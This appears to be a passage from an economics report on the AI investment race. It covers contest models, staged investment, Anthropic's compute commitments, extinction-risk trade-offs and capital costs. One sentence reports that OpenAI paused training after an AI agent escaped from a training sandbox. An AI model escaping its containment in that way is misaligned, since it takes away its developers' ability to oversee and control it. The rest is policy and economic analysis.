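An AI model's value depends on how it compares with the alternatives, so each firm's progress makes its rivals' models depreciate faster, whereas a machine wears out at much the same rate whatever other firms buy. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, because firms must keep investing just to hold their position. Even the market leader loses value quickly if it stops investing.

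Suppose a model is worth $100 billion and its investors require a 10 percent return. If it loses 20 percent of its value a year, its owner needs to earn $30 billion a year from it after running costs and must invest $20 billion a year to keep its value constant. If faster rivals raise the loss to 50 percent, the owner needs to earn $60 billion and invest $50 billion.

Mutual devaluation therefore makes staying in the race more expensive and entering it less attractive, so it could raise or lower the sector's spending. A firm that foresees devaluation may not enter, while a firm that has already built data centers and won customers may keep spending to protect them.

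Zhang and Zhang also describe why the prize would grow. As AI gets cheaper, businesses redesign their software to use more of it, with longer reasoning and more tools, so total demand for compute rises. They confirm their results with a calibrated simulation, but it uses only the mechanisms in their equations. It therefore shows that the theory is consistent, which is weaker evidence than data on actual firms would be.

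### Does the winner take everything?

The contest described so far has only one winner. *The AI investment race* cites a 1996 model by Derek Clark and Christian Riis in which several firms can win. Suppose the market picks winners one at a time by Tullock's rule, and the winners divide the $3.1 trillion equally. With two winners, the four firms spend $1.8 trillion instead of $2.3 trillion, and with three they spend $1.1 trillion. If all four were sure of an equal share, none would have reason to spend money on the contest.

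Zhang and Zhang point to user feedback, which helped Google in search, as one reason to expect a single winner. If developers learn from this data faster than it goes out of date, a market of equal competitors tips toward one of them. The effect is weaker among corporate customers, who pay the most, because labs have limited access to their data.

*The AI Gold Rush* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, compares the industry to cloud computing, where several companies can succeed but only if they can afford enormous investment. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, think models are becoming a commodity and that firms will gain market power by building AI into their customers' operations. Their argument partly relies on capabilities reaching a plateau, which the rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores contradicts. Their other premise, that open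 models approach the quality of closed ones, has held up better.

Lock-in is stronger in hardware. Nvidia and the hyperscalers (the few companies that own the largest cloud data centers) have multi-year contracts with TSMC and the memory makers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that new entrants can't match these contracts in a reasonable time. A firm could therefore fail to build the winning model and still hold a valuable position in computing capacity.

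Imitation reduces firms' incentive to spend in two ways. It shrinks the prize, which is why the winner in the example keeps only 5 percent of the gain. It also gives the losers something, and a firm competes only for the difference between what it would get by winning and what it would get by losing. If the winner received $2 trillion of the $3.1 trillion and the three losers divided the rest equally, that difference would be about $1.6 trillion. The four firms would then spend a total of $1.2 trillion.

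Data centers that keep their value instead raise gross spending. If every firm could recover half of its outlay by renting out its chips, each dollar spent would have a net cost of 50 cents, and the four firms would spend $4.7 trillion, more than the whole prize. Their net cost would still be $2.3 trillion. The danger is that the firms count on this recovery and then all try to rent out or sell their chips at once, as in the BIS model's bust.

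### Unequal rivals and limited budgets

Rivals spend the most in total when they are evenly matched. Two equal firms spend $1.6 trillion between them. If one firm's dollars count twice as much as the other's, perhaps because its algorithms are better, it wins two times out of three and total spending falls to $1.4 trillion. If the leader's dollars count ten times as much, the total falls to $0.5 trillion, because the follower has little chance of winning and the leader can stay ahead without spending much. With more firms, the weakest may not enter. When three equal firms are already competing, a fourth should stay out if its dollars count for less than two-thirds as much as theirs.

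AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026) cites data on British firms in which the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that innovation rose with competition, peaked when firms were evenly matched, and fell as competition became more intense. The article places the United States and China close to the point where both spend the most.

The leading AI firms also seem closely matched enough to keep each other spending. *The Warring States Period*, an essay on the frontier labs, describes how Alphabet trailed OpenAI and Anthropic in the first half of 2025, then recovered with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, helped by a decade of investment in its own chips. A follower with that much computing capacity has little reason to give up. Followers also may not know how far behind they are, because labs don't release their strongest models right away.

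The firms may not be able to afford the spending the theory predicts. Wachter and Wachter give these figures for capital expenditure by company.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $132 billion | $200 billion | $285 billion | $617 billion |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $180 billion | $255 billion | $526 billion |
| Microsoft | $65 billion | $175 billion | $250 billion | $490 billion |
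| Meta | $72 billion | $135 billion | $195 billion | $402 billion |
| Oracle | $21 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion | $191 billion |

Each of the largest firms could now spend roughly $0.58 trillion over three years, the amount that the example assigns to each rival. This doesn't confirm the model, because the prize is invented and the budgets cover more than AI.

The firms can't fund all of this spending from current income. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin, projects that they will rely increasingly on debt, so lenders will help decide how much they spend. According to TechNode Global, Chia Der Jiun, who heads Singapore's monetary authority, told a conference that the race might slow if someone won it or if investors lost faith and raised the cost of financing.

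A spending limit on every firm would help them all. If none of the four could spend more than $0.2 trillion, each would still have a one-in-four chance of the $3.1 trillion prize, and its expected profit would triple to $0.58 trillion. If only three were limited, the fourth would benefit most, spending about $0.76 trillion and winning 56 percent of the time.

### When the rivals are states

A firm can stay out of a contest and lose nothing, but a rival's victory could leave a state less secure whether or not it competed. This possible harm widens the gap between winning and losing, so each state is willing to spend more.

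Suppose two equal states each value winning at $3.1 trillion. If losing costs them nothing beyond what they spend, each spends $0.78 trillion, just as two firms would. If losing also costs $3.1 trillion in security, the difference between winning and losing doubles to $6.2 trillion, and each state spends $1.55 trillion. The gains and losses from the outcome cancel out on average, so each state expects to end up $1.55 trillion worse off than if the contest had never begun. Each still competes because staying out would cost it $3.1 trillion, whereas a firm facing the same expected loss from competing would stay out. The value of the prize therefore doesn't cap what a state can rationally spend.

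This logic applies to very few countries. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), argues that AI is a first-past-the-post race for the United States and China, since leadership in it could decide which of them is the dominant power. For other states, the difference between winning and losing is small, because open models catch up within months and let them get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building frontier models.

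Even for the two leaders, the harm from losing depends on how long the winner's lead lasts and what the winner could do with it. If the loser had similar capabilities six months later and nothing irreversible happened in between, the harm could be modest. If the winner could use those months to disable the loser's defenses or block its AI program, the harm could exceed the value of any commercial prize.

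Both states would gain from an agreement to spend less, but each would be tempted to break it, as the four firms were, and no court could enforce it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites proposals to sustain US-Chinese cooperation through the threat of sabotage. That threat would reduce the gain from breaking the agreement only if each side could detect what the other was building. In the paper's model, developers' internal capabilities become visible only after a delay, so a state could gain an advantage before its rival noticed.

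## Paying in stages as revenue and evidence arrive

The firms in the contest models set their budgets once, but a real firm can spend part of the money, look at the result and then decide whether to spend the rest. Economists call this a real option, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to invest further after learning more.

In the running example, an owner that keeps 5 percent of the gain loses $0.38 trillion on average if it commits $1 trillion at once for a 20 percent chance of $3.1 trillion. Suppose that the owner can instead spend $0.1 trillion on a first stage that shows whether the whole project will work, and pays the other $0.9 trillion only if it will:

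*expected gain = 0.2 × ($3.1 trillion − $0.9 trillion) − $0.1 trillion = $0.34 trillion*

The total cost and the chance of success haven't changed. The owner is $0.72 trillion better off on average because it saves $0.9 trillion in the 80 percent of cases where the project would have failed. This assumes that the first stage shows with certainty whether the project would succeed and causes no delay. The figures calculated from the example are illustrations, not forecasts.

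### Why a profitable project can be worth postponing

The textbook rule is to invest whenever the present value of a project's expected income is at least its cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, shows that this rule fails when a firm can't get its money back and could have waited. He later developed the theory with Avinash Dixit in *Investment under Uncertainty*, the first detailed account of it.

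Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At a 10 percent discount rate, the factory's expected income is worth $1,100, so building now earns an expected $300. But a firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price rises, can expect $386 in today's money. Building now is the better choice only if the factory costs less than $642, so its expected income must be worth at least 1.7 times its cost.

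A more general version, which McDonald and Siegel published in 1986, lets the project's value drift up and down at random. The firm should invest once

*value ÷ cost = β ÷ (β − 1)*

*β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}*

where *r* is the risk-free interest rate, *σ* is the yearly volatility of the project's value, and *δ* is the yearly cost of delay as a share of that value. The cost of delay includes lost income and ground lost to competitors. The table gives the required ratio at an interest rate of 4 percent.

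| Yearly volatility | Delay costs 4% a year | Delay costs 8% a year | Delay costs 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 6.3 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

Pindyck considered volatility of 20 to 30 percent conservative for many projects. The last row and the last column are guesses at what an AI race might look like. In the report's first example, a $1 trillion outlay had an expected present value of about $1.5 trillion, which passes the textbook test but clears only three of the nine hurdles in the table. Uncertainty greatly increases the payoff needed to justify investing now, but most of that increase disappears when delay is costly.

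The rule applies only to money the firm can't recover. A firm can't recover what it spends on chip time and electricity for a training run. It can rent out or sell its chips, though Pindyck gives computers as an example of equipment that resells for much less than it cost, even when new.

### When a firm has to spend to find out

Waiting to invest helps only if new information will arrive without the investment. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, distinguishes what a firm can learn only by building from outside conditions that change whether or not it builds.

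In one of his examples, a project worth $2.80 needs a first phase costing $1. There is an even chance that it will also need a second phase costing $4. The average cost is $3, so the textbook rule rejects the project. But a firm that pays for the first phase and abandons the project if it needs the second earns 40 cents on average. In another example, a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next year. Building now earns 20 cents, and waiting to see the new price earns 60 cents on average.

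AI involves both kinds of uncertainty. Somebody has to train a larger model to find out what it can do, which favors starting. Chip prices, regulation and the stock of published algorithms change regardless of what any one firm does, which favors waiting, especially for a follower that can learn from its rivals' releases.

### What an imperfect first stage is worth

No affordable first stage would settle whether a trillion-dollar project will work. Let *a* be the chance of an encouraging result if the project would succeed, and *b* the chance of an equally encouraging result if it would fail. If the owner continues after an encouraging result, then, in trillions of dollars,

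*expected gain = 0.44a − 0.72b − 0.1*

A ten-percentage-point increase in the rate at which the first stage wrongly looks promising costs $72 billion, while the same increase in the rate at which it wrongly looks discouraging costs $44 billion. The next table assumes that the two error rates are equal.

| How often the first stage is right | Chance of success after an encouraging result | Expected gain |
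|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $0.34 trillion |
| 90% | 69% | $0.22 trillion |
| 80% | 50% | $0.11 trillion |
| 70% | 37% | −$0.01 trillion |
| 60% | 27% | −$0.10 trillion |

The second stage pays only if its chance of success is above 29 percent ($0.9 trillion ÷ $3.1 trillion). If the first stage is right 60 percent of the time, the chance is still below 29 percent after a good result, so the owner should stop either way and has wasted the $0.1 trillion spent on the first stage.

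Delay reduces the gain from paying in stages less than bad information does. If the first stage takes two years and delays both the second payment and the payoff, the gain from a perfect test falls from $0.34 trillion to $0.26 trillion at a 10 percent discount rate. Cheaper compute could offset that loss.

### How AI companies stage their spending

AI developers arrived at a similar approach without needing option theory. A model brings in revenue, investors and suppliers respond by providing more capacity, and the developer uses that capacity to train the next model.

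Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026, shows this cycle in unusual detail. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up 1,300 percent on a year earlier (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Revenue in the third quarter alone was $17.0 billion. Annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), up $10 billion in a month (TMTPost, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*, 2026).

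Compute has become easier to pay for as a result. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of revenue a year later. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, which suggests that it has used little of its investors' money so far.

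Some of the outside money also comes in stages. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Cape Fear Advisors writes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Amazon's credit line becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity.

The compute contracts are less flexible. This table shows the obligations that Anthropic disclosed in November 2026.

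| Obligation | Amount |
|---|---|
| All purchases and leases, to 2045 | $900.9 billion |
| Due within 12 months of September 30, 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Expected by the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| Owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity | at least $276.2 billion |
| Conditional, or open to termination | $213.8 billion |

The first three figures come from *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). The minimum payments come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and fall due only as the clouds deliver the capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the last row includes contracts that depend on a supplier finding finance, buildings or permits. Part of that $213.8 billion therefore reflects the risk that capacity won't arrive, which doesn't give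 Anthropic a way to leave its commitments.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX comes closest to a real option. Under the original terms, reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), Anthropic would pay a reduced fee while capacity grew in May and June 2026, then $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic has since enlarged the contract to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, and neither side can give notice before January 2027.

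Flexibility in buying compute costs extra. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. Its compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and it had an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to the short-term compute and to matching employees' donations to charity.

Under a program called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic also secures data center sites and power early because they take a long time to arrange. It waits to order chips, which age quickly, until it knows better what it needs.

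### The danger of buying too early

Wachter and Wachter quote a forecast by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that the industry will spend several trillion dollars a year on infrastructure by 2028 or 2029. Anthropic is still careful about how much of that infrastructure it promises to buy. It warns in its prospectus that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its existing commitments, and that it expects growth to slow.

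Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. Most pay by usage and can cut back or leave with little or no notice, and in June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue. Cape Fear Advisors estimate that revenue over the four quarters after September will be $81.7 billion if growth slows sharply and $193.6 billion if growth continues at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic's $70.7 billion in payments due over those quarters would take 87 percent of revenue in the slow case and 37 percent in the fast one. The slow case already looks too pessimistic, since sales in October were running at $81 billion a year.

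The later years are harder to judge. The remaining payments through 2030 average about $117 billion a year, so Anthropic's sales must grow by almost half just to cover them. Small errors in forecasting growth also compound. A firm that orders compute two years ahead, expecting revenue to triple each year, will have 44 percent of its planned revenue if sales only double each year.

### What weakens staging

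Long lead times force a firm to order the second stage before seeing the result of the first. Anthropic has already signed up for $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). According to Wachter and Wachter, Microsoft's leases on facilities that hadn't yet opened grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, with start dates as late as 2031. If the owner in the example had to commit to half of the second stage before the first stage's result was known, its expected gain of $0.34 trillion would become an expected loss of $0.02 trillion.

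A firm that waits for good news may also have too little capacity when the news comes. In Wachter and Wachter's model, firms must install capital before they learn whether AI productivity will jump, so a higher chance of a jump makes them invest more today.

An exit clause moves the risk to the supplier. If Anthropic gives SpaceX 90 days' notice, SpaceX still owns the chips and has to find another customer, probably at a time when demand is weak everywhere. The sector as a whole is therefore less free to stop than the labs are under their contracts.

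A small first stage can also miss abilities that appear only at scale. Epoch AI finds that progress on a task is fairly predictable once more compute starts to bring real gains, but that some tasks show no gains at first. In 2025 it gave the example of proving a substantial new theorem without human help, which AI can now do. An investor who stopped funding because of that early lack of progress would have stopped too soon.

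Rivals are the usual reason for not waiting. Pindyck gives the example of a firm whose competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* surveys models that combine real options with game theory to study the trade-off between waiting and acting before a rival does. Anthropic makes a similar argument to investors. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

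A rival has to pose a large threat to justify skipping the first stage. An owner with a 5 percent share loses money by committing the full $1 trillion at once, so a rival gives it no reason to. With a 10 percent share, committing at once gains $0.24 trillion, while a two-year first stage that was always right would gain $0.78 trillion if no rival could win in the meantime. Committing at once is better only if a rival has more than a 61 percent chance of taking the whole prize during those two years and committing early would prevent it. If the first stage is right only 80 percent of the time, the threshold falls to 42 percent. Those are high odds for a market where followers have been catching up within months, but they might be realistic if AI research were about to speed up sharply.

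### Whether staging lowers the ceiling

Staging reduces average spending but raises the largest total worth spending. In the two-stage example, the owner expects to spend $0.28 trillion instead of $1 trillion, because it usually stops early. An owner that has to commit everything at once should pay at most $0.62 trillion, or 2 percent of US GDP, for a 20 percent chance of $3.1 trillion. If the first stage is always right, the two stages together could cost up to $2.7 trillion (8.6 percent of GDP) and still be worthwhile. If it is right 80 percent of the time, they could cost up to $1.3 trillion (4.2 percent).

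The main drawback of paying in stages is delay. Suppose that a lab has revenue of $81 billion in its first year, spends half of all its revenue on compute and raises no outside money. Its cumulative spending on compute would pass $1 trillion in the fourth year if revenue tripled every year, in the fifth if it doubled, and in the ninth if it grew 30 percent a year. Outside money would shorten the delay in each case. The delay is longest when revenue grows slowest, which is also when customer demand gives the lab the least reason to continue.

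Staging would lower the ceiling if evidence that transformative AI was achievable appeared only after nearly the full sum had been spent. If fewer than 23 percent of workable projects looked promising after the first stage, that stage wouldn't pay for itself, even if it never made an unworkable project look promising. The owner with a 5 percent share would then spend nothing, because committing the whole $1 trillion at once would also lose money.

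## Risk aversion and catastrophe in the payoff

Apart from GATE, the calculations so far have treated $10 trillion as ten times as good as $1 trillion. But an extra $1,000 matters much more to someone who lives on $5,000 a year than to someone who lives on $500,000, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. If transformative AI makes people rich, much of the money will arrive when they already have plenty, so the payoff in dollars overstates the payoff in welfare. The calculations also leave out the chance that AI kills the people who would have benefited from it.

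### What a doubling is worth

Economists often write the welfare that a person gets from a year's consumption *c* as

*welfare = constant + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)*

where γ, the coefficient of risk aversion, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 2, welfare is a constant minus 1 ÷ *c*. At γ = 1, economists replace the formula with a constant plus the logarithm of *c*, so that every doubling adds the same amount.

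If today's consumption is 1 and risk aversion is γ = 2, doubling consumption adds 0.5 to welfare, doubling it again adds only 0.25, and no increase, however large, can add more than 1 in total. The table shows the most that a person would give up of this year's consumption to be richer for next year alone.

| Next year's consumption | Largest sacrifice, γ = 1 | Largest sacrifice, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
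| Twice today's | 50% | 33% |
| Four times today's | 75% | 43% |
| Unlimited | Nearly everything | 50% |

A quadrupling brings three times as much extra money as a doubling, but at γ = 2 the sacrifice it justifies is less than a third larger.

The correction is small for the running example, a gain of $10 trillion a year, which is about a tenth of world output. If everyone's consumption rose by a tenth, the dollar figure would overstate the welfare gain by 10 percent at γ = 2. If consumption rose tenfold, it would overstate the gain by a factor of ten. GATE's planner already makes this correction, with a γ of 1.45. The distribution of the gain also matters. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly all of the extra income goes to owners of capital, who already tend to be richer than average.

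### Growth against the risk of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the same formula to AI that might kill everyone. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a small risk of human extinction. Society should keep using the AI as long as

*value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk*

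Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the ratio of growth to risk is 10, which is more than six, so the AI is worth using at first. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth 10 times average consumption.

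| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the right-hand side is only 5, and society should never start for any of these values of γ. Jones made up both risk figures, so the results show how sensitive the answer is to the assumed risk but don't establish whether society should start.

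At γ = 2, even unlimited consumption would justify a one-time extinction risk of at most one in seven, because on Jones's numbers welfare is 6 today and can never exceed 7. The model also implies that richer people should accept less risk. For someone with half the average US consumption, a year of life is worth 2.5 times what they consume in a year, and a 2 percent yearly risk is acceptable. For someone with twice the average, a year of life is worth 13 times their yearly consumption, and even a 1 percent risk is too high.

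Longer lives change the result, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does. Suppose AI would give a person 80 more years of life instead of 40. Without discounting, that person could accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate death in exchange, even at γ = 2 and with no rise in consumption. This comparison ignores future generations, but Jones finds that falling mortality can make large risks acceptable even when society gives the future nearly as much weight as the present.

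Extinction risk also makes the investor's calculation differ from everyone else's. In the running example, which uses illustrative figures, success is worth $15.5 trillion to US residents, or about $46,000 each. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so an extinction risk of just under 0.5 percent would cancel the gain. The 10 percent discount rate is much of the reason this threshold is so low. With no delay or discounting, 40 years of residents' share of the yearly gain would offset a risk of about 3 percent.

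Suppose that success brings a 4 percent risk of extinction. For an owner with a 5 percent capture share and a 20 percent chance of success, expected profit falls by 4 percent, or $25 billion, while US residents face an expected loss of life worth $27 trillion. An owner who sets the budget to maximize profit would therefore give the catastrophe almost no weight.

### Eight percent of GDP for safety

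*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI anyway and asks what society should pay to make it safer. As a rough benchmark, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, though Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

His rule for the best level of spending is

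*safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × extinction risk × value of life*

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones uses 0.01 as a cautious guess for effectiveness and assumes a 1 percent risk. A $10 million life is worth about 180 years of average consumption, and multiplying 0.01 by 1 percent by 180 gives 1.8 percent.

In the full model, the best budget is much larger, at 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the next decade. The baseline assumes that the risk over the decade is 1 percent, that half of it is avoidable, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Halving the assumed risk lowers the best budget to 8.3 percent.

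Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with an extinction risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent and similarly wide ranges for the other main inputs. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly runs where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Allowing risks of up to 10 percent raised the average to 20.7 percent. Jones did not count future generations in any of these figures.

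The 8.1 percent is an average of the best spending levels under 10 million different sets of assumptions, which isn't the same as the best level for a government that doesn't know which set is true. The result also depends heavily on how effective safety spending is, for which there is hardly any evidence. If it were a fifth as effective as in the baseline, the best budget would be zero.

At 2026 GDP, 8.1 percent is about $2.6 trillion a year, more than three times what the five large technology companies are forecast to invest in 2026. This figure doesn't justify larger training runs, because the spending in Jones's model only lowers the risk and doesn't affect income, whereas a more capable AI system could raise the risk. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, describes the money as diverted from the AI race. Jones suggests funding the research with a tax on AI chips, which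 would make every training run more expensive.

### Racing toward a negative payoff

The risk of catastrophe also changes the contest between firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as humans. In their model, being first is enormously valuable, but AGI might bring "doom" for everyone. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes doom less likely but delays AGI.

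When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose that in the Tullock contest between four firms, AGI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe whoever builds it, and each firm's owners would pay $10 trillion to avoid that catastrophe.

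| | Firm competes | Firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Expected winnings (¼ × 90% × $3.1 trillion) | $0.7 trillion | $0 |
| Expected loss from catastrophe | −$1.0 trillion | −$1.0 trillion |
| Total before its own spending | −$0.3 trillion | −$1.0 trillion |

The firm gains by entering the race as long as competing costs less than $0.7 trillion, even though its owners would be better off if nobody built AGI. So large budgets in such a race wouldn't show that the firms expect AGI to make them better off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and finds that well-designed liability rules could deter unsafe releases.

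In the Chicago model's race, bigger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical market size they also lower the risk of doom because firms have more to spend on safety. A firm that credibly commits to going slower can also lead its rivals to slow down. In the Tullock contest, by contrast, a firm whose rivals all cut back had reason to spend more, because it faced no risk of catastrophe.

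The assumption least likely to hold in today's industry is that being first is enormously valuable. If followers keep catching up within months, firms have much less reason to accept such a risk.

### Developers that chose to wait

Two leading developers have recently held back frontier work that they could have continued. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to give it time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic delays next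 frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment and related projects.

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on the limits and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal names neither a first limit nor anyone to enforce it. In September, OpenAI had already unilaterally paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox. It said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

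These decisions suggest that a developer's resources don't alone determine how much it spends on a frontier run. They are weaker evidence that it will spend less overall, because a run that starts in January can cost as much as one that starts in November. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would use the time for post-training, as it might have done anyway. That explanation fits the reassignment of staff less well.

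An agreed limit on capability could have a more lasting effect. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a version of the loss that scaling laws describe. Under a fixed limit, better algorithms and chips would make the largest permitted pretraining run cheaper each year. But the proposal lets limits loosen as safety methods improve, and developers could move their spending to reinforcement learning, whose gains perplexity doesn't capture.

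### What delay costs

If success were certain, a six-week delay would cost the world about $0.7 trillion in the running example, including $0.17 trillion for US residents. At $10 million per life, cutting the risk of extinction by one in 20,000 would justify US residents' share of the cost.

If AI could prevent deaths, delaying it must reduce extinction risk by more to be justified. About 0.9 percent of Americans die each year, or 0.1 percent in six weeks. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, one American in 10,000 would die because of a six-week delay, so the delay would have to reduce extinction risk by about another 0.01 percentage points. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes AI will do far more, and thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

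Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses such gains to argue for developing superintelligence quickly. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough. He finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only existing people count. Giving weight to future generations would make waiting more attractive, because they would lose everything in an extinction but little from a delay.

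Counting lives also strengthens the case for a large budget. In the earlier estimate, raising spending from $0.1 trillion to $1 trillion bought a head start of about a year and a half, worth $8.5 trillion to the world and about $2.1 trillion to US residents. If AI prevented a tenth of US deaths during that time, it would save about 460,000 people, worth another $4.6 trillion at the same $10 million per life. That somewhat overstates the benefit, since most people who die are old and the $10 million figure is for someone aged about 40. It also assumes that the extra money doesn't make the AI more dangerous.

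Faster development might even reduce the total risk. Jones cites Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that humanity may be passing through a dangerous period in which it is advanced enough to destroy itself but too poor to spend enough on protection. Faster growth would then shorten that period.

Delay also gives rivals time to make progress. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its supporters think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei estimates that leading US companies are rarely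 more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size if China's developers kept their pace.

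## What capital markets can finance

A developer that chooses not to wait still has to raise the money. Investors can turn down a project with a positive expected value if it pays off too late, or if its failure would lose them more than they can afford.

### What a cluster has to earn

Suppose an investor pays *K* for a cluster that loses a fraction *δ* of its value each year, and could earn a return of *r* on the same money elsewhere. After a year, the investor has the cluster's earnings and a cluster worth (1 − *δ*) × *K*. To match the alternative,

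*earnings + (1 − δ) × K = (1 + r) × K*

*earnings = (r + δ) × K*

With a required return of 15 percent and depreciation of 25 percent, the user cost of capital is 40 percent a year. A $1 trillion cluster must therefore earn $400 billion in its first year, after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. Of that, $250 billion covers the cluster's loss of value.

Depreciation depends mostly on the chips. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, attributes about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus to computing equipment and one-third to buildings and power. If the equipment loses 35 percent of its value a year and the rest loses 5 percent, the campus as a whole loses about 25 percent. The table varies both inputs. Its figures, like those calculated from the running example below, are illustrations, not forecasts.

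| Equipment's yearly loss of value | Whole cluster's yearly loss | Must earn at a 15% return | Must earn at an 8% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | $500 billion | $430 billion |
| 35% | 25% | $400 billion | $330 billion |
| 20% | 15% | $300 billion | $230 billion |

Longer-lasting chips save $100 billion a year in the 15 percent column, while cheaper capital saves $70 billion. A project can lower its cost of capital to about 8 percent by borrowing 90 percent of the money at 6.6 percent and paying shareholders a 20 percent return on the rest. Lenders offer such terms only if they expect repayment whether or not the AI succeeds.

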